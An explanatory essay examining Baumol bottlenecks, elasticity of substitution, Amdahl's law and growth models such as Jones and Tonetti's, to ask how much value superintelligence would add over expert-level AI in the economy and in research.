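# Baumol bottlenecks and the value of intelligence beyond the expert level

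## What the argument claims and the economics behind it

A Baumol bottleneck is a task or input that limits total output however much the other tasks or inputs improve. The term goes back to William Baumol, an American economist who explained in the 1960s why schools, hospitals and live music keep getting dearer while factory goods get cheaper. Some economists and technologists now apply the idea to artificial intelligence. They compare expert-level AI, which would match skilled professionals at most cognitive work without generally surpassing the best of them, with superintelligence, which would be far better than the best humans at nearly all of it. Their claim is that once the world has expert-level AI, superintelligence would add little. It rests on three premises:

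1. Producing anything, whether a house, a drug or a scientific result, takes several inputs that replace one another poorly: thought, but also machinery, materials, energy, experiments, permits and people willing to change how they work.
2. Intelligence is only one of these inputs.
3. Expert-level AI already makes intelligence abundant, because whoever has one such system can run many copies of it.

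If all this holds, the scarce inputs determine the pace of progress, and a smarter system can do little to change it. The conclusion also depends on a usually unstated assumption that smarter AI leaves the scarce inputs as they are. A system that could design cheaper power plants, or learn the same thing from fewer experiments, would ease the bottleneck.

Most economists who write about bottlenecks ask whether they limit AI at all. Whether they limit the extra value of superintelligence over expert-level AI is a separate question, and answering yes to one does not settle the other. Suppose a scarce input caps output at twice today's level. Superintelligence could add almost nothing if expert-level AI already raises output nearly to that cap, but it could still be worth a great deal if expert-level AI gets only a fifth of the way there.

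Much of the argument's plausibility comes from the history of computing. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that people have about 100 million times more transistors on their desks than in the 1970s but are not 100 million times more productive. A computer inverts a matrix very quickly, but someone still has to decide which matrix to invert. An early version of the point appeared on CITP, the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, about a roughly ten-billion-fold gain in computing power and the "sharply diminishing returns" from turning it into human happiness. The parallel is imperfect because deciding which matrix to invert is itself cognitive work, and expert-level AI would presumably do a good part of it. Jones thinks it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will speed up economic growth, but he expects the large gains to come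 late because the vast majority of these weak links must be eliminated first.

The question matters for policy because, if the argument is right, agreeing not to build superintelligence gives up little. The physicist Anthony Aguirre reaches a similar conclusion by another route in Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future*. He writes that if society stops AI short of superintelligence, "we may lose surprisingly little", since scientists and doctors with powerful AI tools can do most of what people want from it. He concedes that cures will take longer and calls this a real drawback. According to the bottleneck argument, the delay is short if laboratory work and clinical trials set the pace of medicine, but it could be long if thinking does. Support for restraint does not depend on the answer, however. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, written with Nate Soares,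 Eliezer Yudkowsky opposes building superintelligence now because he expects it to kill everyone, but he would consider it a great tragedy if humanity never created smarter-than-human minds.

### Expert-level AI and superintelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including scientific creativity and social skills. *What Good is Superintelligent AI?* (2025) quotes this definition as the canonical one. Expert-level AI is close to what economists call artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, define as the ability to perform all cognitive tasks at least as well as a skilled human. A superintelligence would also meet that definition, so a comparison between the two levels needs to add that expert-level AI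 does not generally exceed the best people.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a bill that Sanders and Casar have proposed in the US Congress, draws the line elsewhere. It counts as superintelligence any system whose capabilities "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, so it would also ban expert-level AI. Someone who accepts the bottleneck argument could not defend the bill by saying that it would give up little of AI's value, because the argument attributes most of that value to expert-level AI.

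The AI of late 2026 makes the line even harder to place. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and its model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that the proof is 17 million lines long in Lean, a language that lets computers check every step, and that independent mathematicians confirmed it with several proof checkers. AI has surpassed the best humans in this part of mathematics.

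Materials research looks different. *FrontierMat* (2026) is a set of problems that practitioners recognised as questions from their own work. All five general-purpose models tested on it solved the same 105 problems, none solved another 129, and few problems fell in between. Models also still fail some visual questions that ordinary people find easy, though the kinds of questions they fail keep changing. On *FlowBench* (2026), a test of spatial judgement, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 85.6% of the questions about nearness right, while human participants got 71.3%. This comparison is rough because people and models answered different subsets. A single system can therefore be superhuman in one field and below expert level in another, so it makes more sense to ask about the value of further intelligence task by task, as the economic models do.

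### Baumol's model of unbalanced growth

Baumol (1967), in *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth*, divided economic activities into those where output per hour of work rises steadily and those where it rises only occasionally. He attributed the difference to the role of labour. People who buy an air conditioner don't care how many hours of work went into it, so manufacturers can keep cutting the hours. In other activities the labour is itself the product, as in a half-hour horn quintet, which takes two and a half hours of musicians' time. Neither critics nor the audience would welcome an attempt to reduce that time. In teaching, parents and colleges treat class size as a measure of quality. Baumol also saw no substitute for a physician's personal attention or a police patrol in a high-crime neighbourhood.

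His model has two sectors and counts only labour. With L₁ and L₂ for the workers in each sector, a and b for constants, and r for the rate of productivity growth, output at time t is

Y₁ = aL₁ in the stagnant sector, and

Y₂ = bL₂e^(rt) in the progressive one.

Workers can change jobs, so wages in the two sectors rise together, and Baumol assumed they rise at the rate r. In the progressive sector, higher productivity exactly offsets higher wages, so the cost of a unit of output stays constant. In the stagnant sector, nothing offsets the rising wage, so unit cost grows at the rate r without limit. In its simplest form, the Baumol effect is that improvements in manufacturing make concerts and schooling more expensive, even though nothing about concerts and schooling has changed.

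What happens next depends on the buyers. If they keep dividing their spending in the same proportions, they get less and less of the stagnant output relative to the other, and it may eventually vanish. Baumol's examples were stately houses, which had already all but gone, and hand-worked furniture, which had shrunk to a luxury trade. But buyers may insist on having the two outputs in a constant ratio, or a government may pay to keep it so. Then workers have to move into the stagnant sector, which ends up with nearly all of them, and the growth rate of the whole economy becomes

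r / (1 + Ke^(rt)),

where K is the number of stagnant-sector workers per progressive-sector worker at the start. This expression falls towards zero. If productivity in the progressive sector grows at 2% a year and each sector starts with half the workers, the economy grows at 1% at first and at 0.24% after a century, by which time 88% of the workforce is in the stagnant sector. Progressive productivity has grown at 2% throughout.

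So the drag on growth appears only when people will not accept much more of one thing as compensation for less of another. Baumol also admitted that the division between his two kinds of activity is a matter of degree. He acknowledged that the mass media had produced close substitutes for live performance, his best-known example of a bottleneck, with very large gains in productivity.

### The elasticity of substitution

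Economists measure how willing or able people are to swap one thing for another with the elasticity of substitution, written σ. Trammell and Korinek explain that if one input becomes 1% cheaper relative to another, buyers who want the most output for their money will use σ% more of it relative to the other. Left and right shoes have an elasticity of zero, since nobody buys extra left shoes because they are cheap. The elasticity between food and other goods is low, and as food became plentiful, people spent a smaller share of their income on it. Factory goods and handmade goods replace each other easily, and as factory goods became plentiful, people spent a larger share of their income on them.

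The standard formula keeps σ constant. For two tasks with outputs x₁ and x₂, and weights w₁ and w₂ that add up to 1, total output is

Y = (w₁·x₁^ρ + w₂·x₂^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Total output is calculated by raising each task's output to the power ρ, taking the weighted average, and raising the result to the power 1/ρ. When σ is below 1, ρ is negative, and a very large number raised to a negative power is close to zero. As task 1 improves without limit, its term in the average therefore shrinks toward zero, and total output approaches a ceiling that depends on task 2. In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) build a model of growth on the property that total output stays finite even when the output of some tasks is infinite. The ceiling disappears at σ = 1, and above 1 producers can do without one of the tasks.

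When several inputs are strong complements and grow at different speeds, total output eventually grows only as fast as the slowest input, and that input's share of the economy's income approaches 100%. Trammell and Korinek note that this result is sometimes called the "Baumol condition". They also note that studies of labour and capital, across many times and settings, estimate the elasticity of substitution, σ, to be well below 1. This reasonably supports the premise that important inputs are poor substitutes for one another, but labour and capital are very broad categories, and Trammell and Korinek warn that σ may change over time.

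### Amdahl's law

Gene Amdahl (1967), then at IBM, described the same limit in computing in the same year. He was arguing against colleagues who wanted to build faster machines by running many processors in parallel. He observed that about 40% of the instructions in a typical production run went on managing data, and that this share had barely changed in ten years. This work seemed to need to run sequentially. A special-purpose machine might halve it, but even if a separate processor handled it, total throughput could reach only five to seven times the sequential rate. Amdahl concluded that effort spent on parallel speed was wasted unless sequential speed improved by nearly as much.

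Amdahl's paper has no equations. Engineers later put his point as a formula:

speedup = 1 / (s + p/N),

where s is the share of the work that must run in sequence, p is the rest, and N is the number of processors. If a tenth of the work is sequential, no number of processors will make the program more than ten times faster. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) carries the formula over to people working with AI: the part of a job that is new, and so needs human judgement, takes the place of s.

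Gustafson's law of 1988, which the same paper cites, is a well-known reply. People who get a bigger computer usually run bigger problems rather than the same problem faster, and the sequential share of bigger problems is often tiny. Something similar could happen with intelligence if cheap expert thinking led people to choose projects that need a lot of thought and few scarce inputs. Amdahl himself granted that engineers had overcome each earlier obstacle in single-processor machines, even though it was hard to foresee how they would overcome the next.

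### A worked example with two tasks

Take two equally weighted tasks, say designing drugs and testing them, that both start at 1, and set σ = 1/2. Then ρ = −1 and the formula turns into the harmonic mean:

Y = 2 / (1/x₁ + 1/x₂).

AI makes workers more productive at design but not at testing. The results depend on whether workers can move from design to testing, the slow task.

| Productivity in the improved task | Output, workers fixed in place | Output, workers free to move |
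|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.37 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 2.31 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 3.31 |
| 1,000 | 2.00 | 3.76 |
| infinite | 2 | 4 |

With workers fixed in place, a tenfold gain raises output to 2/(0.1 + 1), or 1.82, and an infinite gain raises it to 2. Amdahl's formula gives the same numbers when half the work is sequential. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* uses the similar example of an economy that writes think-pieces and constructs buildings, where writing a hundred times faster may only double the economy. When workers can move, about three quarters of them go to testing after a tenfold gain, and output reaches 2.31. In the limit of an infinite gain, all of them go to testing, testing doubles, and output reaches 4.

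The returns shrink because the improved task becomes a smaller share of total value. Improving a task by 1% raises output by 1% times that share. Design's share starts at one half and, with workers fixed, falls to 9% after a tenfold gain and 1% after a hundredfold gain, so further progress in design barely raises output.

The tenfold gain can represent expert-level AI, and the infinite gain superintelligence. If workers can't move between tasks, expert-level AI achieves 82% of the possible gain in output, and superintelligence raises output by only another 10%. This is the bottleneck argument in its simplest form. If workers can move, expert-level AI achieves 44% of the possible gain, and superintelligence raises output by a further 73%. Each tenfold step still brings less than the one before, multiplying output by 2.31, then 1.43, then 1.14. But the 73% increase is sizable, even though one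 task in the model never improves.

The choice of σ matters even more. With workers fixed and σ at 1/4, a tenfold gain lifts output to 1.26, and an infinite gain adds almost nothing more. With σ at 0.8, the tenfold gain lifts output to 2.69 and the ceiling is 16, so nearly all the benefit lies beyond the expert level. An elasticity below 1 guarantees a ceiling, but expert-level AI may still fall far short of it. Coey (2025) makes a related point with an economy of houses and computer code, where measured growth can fall to zero while people become far richer. This happens because the price of code collapses and statisticians weight each sector by its share of spending. He adds that σ can change, since a shortage of one good rewards anyone who invents a substitute for it.

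These figures also all assume that testing stays at its original productivity. If AI instead doubles productivity in testing while design stays at ten and workers keep their current tasks, output is 3.33, whereas unlimited progress in design alone could raise it to at most 2. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) similarly distinguishes, for AI research, between AI that does more work per unit of computing power and AI that leaves fewer tasks to humans alone. In the two-task economy, a superintelligence would add very little extra value by only designing drugs better, but a lot if it found a way to halve the work of a trial.

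## How tasks that stay slow hold back the whole economy

Growth economists have extended the two-task example to a whole economy, in which research depends on slow steps as much as production does. They start from the fact that US income per person has risen by about 2% a year for 150 years. Electrification, the combustion engine, antibiotics, semiconductors and the internet all arrived in that time, and none of them seems to have changed the long-run rate. Timothy Taylor, managing editor of the journal that published Charles Jones's essay on AI, argues in *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (Conversable Economist, 2026) that AI probably won't change that rate much for a decade or two either. Jones mentions a gloomier possibility, that each great invention only kept growth from slowing and that AI will do the same.

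Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones set out the starting model in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019). They treated AI as the latest round in a long process of machines taking over tasks from people. In their model, machines and people never get better at any given task. The only change is in the automation share, the fraction of tasks that machines perform, which rises along a path that the economists impose. The tasks left to people can hold back growth for as long as any remain, but growth can explode if AI takes over every task in both production and research.

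Jones and Tonetti modeled machines and people as improving at different speeds, and tried to measure those speeds from seventy years of US data. Their paper is the most detailed case for slow growth under AI, though its numbers have changed a lot between drafts.

### Tasks as complements, machines and workers as substitutes

Farming takes tilling, planting and harvesting, and no amount of planting makes up for a failure to harvest. In the language of economics, the tasks are complements, with an elasticity of substitution (σ) below 1. Within a single task, however, one method can fully replace another. People have tilled the soil by hand, then with an ox and a plough, and now with a satellite-guided tractor. Jones and Tonetti therefore write the output of task i as

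Yᵢ = aᵢKᵢ + bᵢLᵢ,

where Kᵢ is the capital used in the task, Lᵢ is the labour, and aᵢ and bᵢ are the amounts that one unit of each can produce. If a unit of capital costs r and a unit of labour costs w, a firm uses machines whenever aᵢ/r is at least as large as bᵢ/w. Automation happens when machines get good enough, or wages high enough, to tip this comparison.

When a firm replaces a worker with a machine, the two cost the same, so the switch itself adds nothing to productivity. Productivity rises afterwards, because the machine keeps improving and the worker mostly doesn't. How much automation contributes to growth therefore depends on how much of that later improvement one credits to it.

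The list of tasks in Jones and Tonetti's model never grows. They treat inventions as new ways of doing existing tasks, partly because every task in the model is essential, so a new one would be another weak link and could lower output. They considered adding new goods but left that for future work.

They set σ at 0.3, citing two kinds of evidence. The first is estimates of the elasticity between capital and labour, which average 0.3 in one survey, though recent papers find 0.4 to 0.5 or 0.5 to 0.7. These estimates already include firms' freedom to hand more tasks to machines when wages rise, so the elasticity between tasks should be lower. The second is computers' share of income, which rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the dot-com boom and has since fallen to 3.0%, even though computers have become vastly more powerful. If computing easily replaced other inputs, that share should have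 grown. This is decent evidence that σ has been below 1 for computing, but it doesn't distinguish 0.3 from 0.7, and that difference matters a great deal.

### What infinite productivity in some tasks is worth

Suppose AI makes one group of tasks infinitely productive and leaves all the others as they were. With ρ = (σ − 1)/σ as before, total output follows

Y^ρ = w₁·x₁^ρ + w₂·x₂^ρ.

Let the first group earn a share s of the economy's income. In competitive markets, that share equals the first term divided by the sum, so the second term equals (1 − s)·Y^ρ. Because ρ is negative, the first term vanishes when x₁ becomes infinite. The new level of output, Y′, then satisfies

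Y′^ρ = (1 − s)·Y^ρ.

Raising both sides to the power 1/ρ, and using the fact that −1/ρ equals σ/(1 − σ), gives

Y′/Y = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)).

This formula is attractive because it needs only two numbers, an income share and an elasticity. Software makes up about 2% of US output. About two thirds of output goes to labour, and Jones and Tonetti suppose that half of this pays for cognitive work, which a remote worker with a computer could do. Its share, s, is therefore one third. The gains in total output are as follows.

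| Tasks made infinitely productive | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software (s = 2%) | 0.5% | 0.9% | 2% | 6% |
| Cognitive labour (s = 1/3) | 11% | 19% | 50% | 238% |
| Cognitive labour, if s = 1/2 | 19% | 35% | 100% | 700% |

At σ = 0.3, unlimited free software would raise the country's output by less than 1%, and unlimited free thinking of every kind would raise it by 19% (the March 2026 draft prints 18%). These are one-time gains. Spread over twenty years, the 19% gain would add less than one percentage point to annual growth.

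These results depend heavily on σ, and its value has changed between versions of Jones's essay. MBI Deep Dives' *The Slow Singularity*, an investor newsletter, quotes an earlier draft that used σ = 0.5 and found a gain of 50% from the same experiment. The published version, as Conversable Economist reports it, again has a gain of 19%, but this time cognitive labour accounts for half of all inputs. The formula gives that result at σ = 0.2. Nothing about AI changed between these versions, so anyone who quotes the 19% should also quote the elasticity.

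The formula also holds everything else fixed, including which tasks people do. Half the workforce, measured by wages, would have lost its old job. If those people moved into the remaining human tasks and did them as well as the current workers, labour in those tasks would double, and the same equations would give a gain of 48% at σ = 0.3.

A tenfold gain again represents expert-level AI and an infinite gain superintelligence, but this time the gains are in the cognitive third of the economy and everyone stays in place. At σ = 0.3, a doubling raises output by 14%, the tenfold gain by 18.9%, and the infinite gain by 19.0%. At σ = 0.5, the tenfold gain raises output by 43% and the infinite gain by 50%. At σ = 0.75, they raise it by 80% and 238%. So with the elasticity that Jones and Tonetti prefer, superintelligence that only does cognitive work better adds almost nothing to the gain from expert-level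 AI, but with an elasticity only moderately above the estimates they cite, it adds more than expert-level AI does.

### What past automation contributed

Total factor productivity is the part of output that growth in labour and capital cannot account for. In the US private business sector it grew by 1.2% a year between 1950 and 2023. Jones and Tonetti split this growth into a baseline and a boost from machines:

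productivity growth = baseline + (capital's share of income) × (how much faster machines improve than people).

The baseline covers people getting better at given tasks and anything else that raises output on all tasks at once. They estimate that it grew by at most −0.1% a year, so it added nothing to growth. They find this plausible because the official data already exclude the effects of more schooling, and a graduate today is probably not much better at inverting a matrix by hand than a graduate in 1950. Machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. Multiplied by capital's average share of 35%, that gap accounts for all of the growth.

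They then imagine that automation had stopped in 1950, with machines still improving at their historical pace but only in the tasks they already performed. The economy would have lost 87% of its productivity growth. As machine output became plentiful and cheap, capital's share of income would have fallen to almost nothing, instead of reaching 42%, and further improvements in the machines would have added little to growth. If automation had stopped in 1987, the loss would have been 57% in motor vehicles, 50% in retail and in software, and 20% in computers.

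This experiment is relevant to superintelligence because it separates the effect of machines doing more tasks from the effect of machines doing the same tasks better. These estimates suggest that better machines raised growth in the past mainly because people kept finding new tasks for them. If a superintelligence only did better at the jobs expert-level AI already handled, the economy would resemble the one in which automation stopped in 1950, whereas if it could take on jobs that expert-level AI couldn't do, the economy would resemble the one we actually had.

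The estimates are less reliable than their precision suggests. Official statistics cover output, wages and capital, but not which tasks machines perform. Jones and Tonetti considered hiring research assistants to collect this information, but instead used Deep Research, a tool in OpenAI's ChatGPT that searches and summarises sources. For each industry, the model listed 100 to 150 essential tasks that people could in principle perform and that existed throughout the period. It also estimated how far firms had automated each task in each decade, and the economists averaged the answers. For private business, the automation share rises from a third in 1950 to 81% in 2023, so machines took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year. The printed instructions for the car industry refer to the fraction of *farms* that have automated a task, evidently a leftover from the version for agriculture.

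The calculation also depends on the assumption that firms tend to automate the tasks with the highest labour costs first. Jones and Tonetti justify this with Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks that are hard for people, such as chess, are often easy for machines, and vice versa.

With σ at 0.1 instead of 0.3, the loss of productivity growth from stopping automation in 1950 falls from 87% to 57%. With σ at 0.5, it rises to 134%, so productivity would have shrunk. But if ChatGPT overestimated the pace of automation by a factor of two, the estimated advantage of machines over people drops from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and in software it becomes negative. The paper doesn't give a figure for lost growth in that case. These are lower bounds, so the true advantage could be larger, but the main historical finding still depends on ChatGPT's estimates being accurate to within a factor of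 two. Earlier versions also had different numbers. The February abstract of Jones and Tonetti put the advantage of machines at at least 5 points, and Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk they gave that month, attributes "around half" of past economic growth to automation, though economic growth is broader than productivity growth.

### Two simulated futures

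To look ahead, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. New ideas make machines much better and people slightly better. When machines take over more tasks, output rises. Research receives a share of that output, so it gets more resources, and machines improve faster still. They call this loop a flywheel. Weak links slow each cycle because research also consists of complementary tasks. Benjamin Jones has developed this point in a separate model of research. Jones and Tonetti assume that people improve at 0.5% a year, a figure they chose "via introspection".

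In one simulation, AI continues the historical pattern and machines keep their advantage of 3.6 points a year. Growth rises only from 2% to 2.5% by 2075. In the other, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, where their advantage is 9.5 points. Growth then passes 6% in 2030 and approaches 10% in 2040, and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless people must always perform some tasks. Newer slides by Jones, from May 2026, raise growth in the faster simulation to 7.3% in 2030 and 13% in 2040, but barely change the slower one.

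Jones describes the result as growth that could explode, "but slowly". This is slow only compared with an explosion within a few years, as some people expect, because an economy growing at 13% doubles in less than six years. The fast simulation is not a forecast, because it assumes that machines everywhere improve at the computer industry's pace from the start. That assumption puts growth in 2020, the first year, at 4.2%, twice the historical average.

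What happens in the very long run depends on the last few tasks:

- If people must always perform some of them, growth rises for a while and then sinks to the 0.5% a year at which people improve, much as Baumol described. Jones and Tonetti suggest that sitting with a confused dementia patient through the night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten class will stay human for several decades at least. Under their formula, infinite productivity in 95% of all tasks would raise output only 3.6-fold.
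- If machines can eventually perform every task, human labour stops limiting anything, and growth explodes.
- If the human share of tasks shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it, the result depends on the strength of the flywheel.

Jones and Tonetti measure that strength with a number Φ, which is roughly

Φ = (0.5% + x/(1 − σ)) / 3%,

where x is the share of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year, 0.5% is the rate at which people improve, and 3% is the initial growth of total output. Above 1, each round of growth sets off a bigger one, and growth explodes. Below 1, growth settles at Φn/(1 − Φ), where n is population growth, here 1% a year. The historical pattern gives a Φ of 0.95 and a final growth rate of 19% a year, which the economy takes a very long time to approach. The computer industry's pace gives about 2.

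A value of 0.95 is close to the threshold. With the historical pace of automation and the other inputs unchanged, setting σ to 0.5, as in the earlier draft, gives a Φ of 1.3 in this approximation, and growth eventually explodes without any break from the past. With σ at 0.2, Φ is about 0.88, and growth settles near 7%. The model therefore provides much better evidence that weak links delay an acceleration than it does about where the acceleration ends. On the historical path, the three cases look the same for the next 75 years, so it would hardly be possible to distinguish them using data from this century.

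### Intelligence as a complement to physical work

This model represents AI only as capital that improves quickly, with no separate variable for intelligence. *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* (Kording and Marinescu, 2025) gives intelligence its own variable. Konrad Kording works on AI and Ioana Marinescu is an economist, and they wanted to turn the dispute between AI researchers and economists into a disagreement about measurable parameters.

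They divide the economy into an intelligence sector, which does everything that people can do remotely, and a physical sector. Each has its own kind of capital, and workers move freely between the two. Surgery, arguing a case in court and teaching in a classroom demand a lot of thought, but count as physical because someone has to be there. The intelligence sector is still large, since 60% of workers could work from home at the height of the Covid-19 pandemic. They combine the two sectors into total output with an elasticity of substitution below 1, borrowed from estimates for capital and labour in manufacturing.

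As long as the physical side stays the same, the marginal return to intelligence falls towards zero however fast AI grows. AI could write better teaching materials, but a teacher still has to deliver them to a room full of children. A smarter controller can raise a car factory's throughput and cut its scrap, but only up to the mechanical limits of the line. Kording and Marinescu add that no known recipe dramatically increases how much people enjoy their food.

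They also simulate AI capital that doubles every six months. Wages rise while intelligence work is being automated and level off some time after AI has replaced everyone in that sector. If AI capital doubles only every two years and its products can replace physical ones, wages rise and then fall, but wages can grow without limit once automation is complete. Someone who expects unbounded gains from AI has to believe that virtual products can replace physical ones, or that technology will keep turning physical tasks into virtual ones.

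This model shows more clearly than the infinite-automation formula which resource is scarce once thinking is plentiful. It also gives more direct support to the claim that superintelligence adds little, because it describes returns to intelligence itself. That support is limited, though, because the model represents more AI as more AI capital, which treats a smarter system as equivalent to some number of less capable ones. The evidence for saturation also comes mostly from people and earlier computers: individuals with higher IQs are not proportionately more successful, cognitive ability declines slightly with income among the very highest earners, and each additional researcher contributes less to science. These findings are a poor guide to what happens well above the human range, because a superintelligence would differ from people far more than they differ from one another, and because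 smarter individuals compete with their peers for the same jobs.

### Innovation aimed at bottlenecks, digital workers and robots

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) praises Jones and Tonetti's work as history but doubts it will change many optimists' minds, because a growth economist ten years ago would already have known its building blocks.

One of Coey's objections is that the model has a single stock of ideas that improves machines on all tasks, whereas inventors direct their research toward bottlenecks. A bottleneck task takes a growing share of income, so anyone who can speed it up could earn a fortune. He is right, but this was also true during the seventy years that Jones and Tonetti measured, when firms were already trying to automate their most expensive tasks and growth was still 2%. The objection therefore holds only if AI makes bottlenecks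 easier to attack than before. Coey thinks it may, by helping scientists combine earlier work and choose better hypotheses, and he argues that the model's fixed parameters for research cannot capture this. Superintelligence could plausibly differ from expert-level AI here, since it might find ways around obstacles that have defeated every expert, as well as doing expert work faster.

He also suggests adding digital workers, a kind of labour that grows with investment in AI instead of with the population. This would ease what he calls the main drag on growth. But digital workers without bodies can only do cognitive tasks, and the infinite-automation formula already allows for unlimited numbers of them for those tasks. If that formula is right, they help with the remaining tasks only by freeing people to do them. A similar limit applies to recursive self-improvement, AI that builds better AI.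 The model cannot represent it because AI ideas and all other ideas form one stock. Faster self-improvement could bring the gains forward by years, but it would raise the ceiling only if the improved AI could take on new tasks or improve the slow ones.

Coey's remark about people and machines working together may be the most serious objection. Jones and Tonetti assume that either a machine or a person performs a task, so a computer never makes a worker better at it. Yet an electrician with an AI assistant may rewire a house faster. Once cognitive work is unlimited, a 1% improvement across the remaining tasks raises total output by 1%. A 20% improvement in those tasks would add more to output than infinite productivity in all cognitive labour did at σ = 0.3. Coey doesn't build the alternative model, and he concedes that "it takes a model to beat a model".

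In Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), the investor Peter McCluskey expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, more than twice the 13% of Jones's fastest simulation. He thinks nearly all of the gap comes from different assumptions about when robots will match a typical person at general labour. He expects this around 2030, while he reads Jones's slower simulation as putting it in the 2040s or later. In his view, recent AI broke the historical trend by learning skills that carry over from one task to another, and the data, which end between 2017 and 2023, barely reflect that. He argues that software is no longer the main obstacle to useful robots, and that the remaining work is fairly ordinary hardware engineering.

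McCluskey concludes that the elasticity, σ, stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human labour. Carl Shulman, a researcher who expects AI to remove most such limits, answers Baumol arguments in a similar way. The conclusion holds in the model, where human labour is the only slow input, but in a real economy some other input would become the scarce one. McCluskey expects energy to limit growth after 2030, and how severely it would do so depends on how well other inputs can replace it, which is again an elasticity. His timetable also assumes that rapid progress on cognitive tests will extend to physical work, where the evidence is much thinner. His argument mainly supports the view that AI with robots can get past human bottlenecks at roughly human level. If he is right, expert-level AI is worth far more than Jones and Tonetti estimate, but this doesn't tell us how much superintelligence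 would add to that.

Other experts disagree in a similar way. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues found that experts' forecasts differ mainly because the experts disagree about how highly capable AI would affect the economy, and less because they disagree about how soon it will arrive. Better forecasts of AI progress alone would therefore resolve only part of this disagreement.

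### Measured growth and welfare

All these models measure success by output, which can stagnate while people get much richer, as in Coey's economy of houses and code. Coey also cites the economist William Nordhaus's work on lighting, which became so cheap that people gained enormously, though national accounts recorded little of the gain. Coey would rather ask how many industries will change as lighting did than whether the growth rate will fall.

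The fall in measured growth also depends on how statisticians value output. If they used the original prices instead of weighting products by current spending, measured growth in the same economy could stay rapid indefinitely.

This weakens the inference from slow growth to small benefits, but it doesn't make the benefits large. In the simplest version of Coey's economy of houses and code, people want the two in equal amounts and start with half the workforce in each. If programmers became infinitely productive, everyone could build houses, and welfare would double but rise no further. Likewise, if people's satisfaction follows the weak-link formula with σ = 0.3, the 19% ceiling applies to welfare as well as to output. Coey acknowledges in a footnote that cumulative measured growth does track welfare when people would divide their spending the same way at any income. Measured growth and welfare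 diverge when people divide their spending differently as they get richer, or when statisticians miss quality improvements and entirely new products.

New products can slow measured growth even after machines have taken over every task. Suppose that full automation makes all existing goods plentiful and also creates a new good that people want very much but that gets cheaper only slowly. Spending shifts to the new good, and measured growth falls towards the slow rate at which that good gets cheaper. The new good makes nobody worse off, and people may be vastly better off than before automation. So low growth in an economy with advanced AI would not show that human labour was still the bottleneck, or that the technology had brought little benefit.

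Health may be the largest benefit that economic output doesn't measure. Taylor, in Conversable Economist, thinks AI might give people now alive several more decades of healthy life, and that such gains could matter more than its effect on economic growth. Jones uses a value of $10 million per life saved, so removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year of US output per head. A modest improvement in survival could therefore be worth more than the whole annual gain from unlimited cognitive labour. Whether superintelligence would bring that improvement much sooner than expert-level AI depends on how much a lack of better ideas is holding medicine back.

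### Damage to a single link

Jones also applies the $10 million figure to the dangers of AI. A 1% risk of death over two decades would justify spending about 5% of output a year to remove it, if the spending worked. He points out that weak links slow the benefits of AI but "may actually speed up the risks". The idea of weak links owes part of its fame to the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. A few rubber seals, called O-rings, stiffened in the cold and leaked, and the shuttle was destroyed, however well its other parts worked. The economist Michael Kremer later named his theory of production after the O-rings.

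In the formula, disrupting tasks can lower output far more than improving them can raise it. At σ = 0.3, infinite productivity in software raises total output by 0.9%, while cutting the output of the same tasks to a tenth, with no chance to adapt, lowers it by 51%. Jones's example is someone who uses an AI with superhuman programming skills to hack the financial system or a virology lab. Such an attacker needs to break only one link, whereas large gains require improving nearly all of them. Someone who expects little benefit from superintelligence because of the weak-link model therefore cannot assume that its potential for harm is equally small.

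## How much smarter machines speed up research

Extra intelligence ought to matter more in research than almost anywhere else, since one good idea can raise output wherever people use it. Benjamin Jones, who wrote the 2019 paper on AI and growth with Aghion and Charles Jones, models research on its own in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025). He quantifies the marginal return to intelligence, a phrase he takes from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. It means the extra progress gained by making a system smarter while everything else stays the same. His model describes how fast a single laboratory or field advances per dollar spent, whereas the growth models follow a whole economy over decades. The outcome can be anything that research improves, such as solar cell efficiency or the survival of patients with a heart condition.

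### Task share, machine quality and bottleneck strength

The model divides research into tasks, such as framing a question, running an experiment or writing the code for an analysis. People can do all of them and machines can do some. Machines here include microscopes and centrifuges as well as AI. The pace of progress then depends on three quantities:

- γ, the share of research tasks that machines perform;
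- M, how productive machines are, on average, at those tasks;
- θ, the strength of the bottlenecks.

θ is the exponent in the averaging formula, where ρ stood in the two-task economy. As there, a negative value means that the weakest tasks dominate. Benjamin Jones mostly uses θ = −1, the harmonic mean, which is also the form of Amdahl's law. It corresponds to an elasticity of substitution (σ) of one half, so these bottlenecks are milder than the ones Jones and Tonetti assume for the whole economy with σ = 0.3.

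As in Jones and Tonetti's model, a laboratory uses machines only where they are cost-effective. It divides its budget among tasks to make progress as fast as possible, and it can hire any number of researchers and buy any amount of machine time at current prices. Benjamin Jones considers this last assumption a reasonable starting point because research is only about 3% of the economy.

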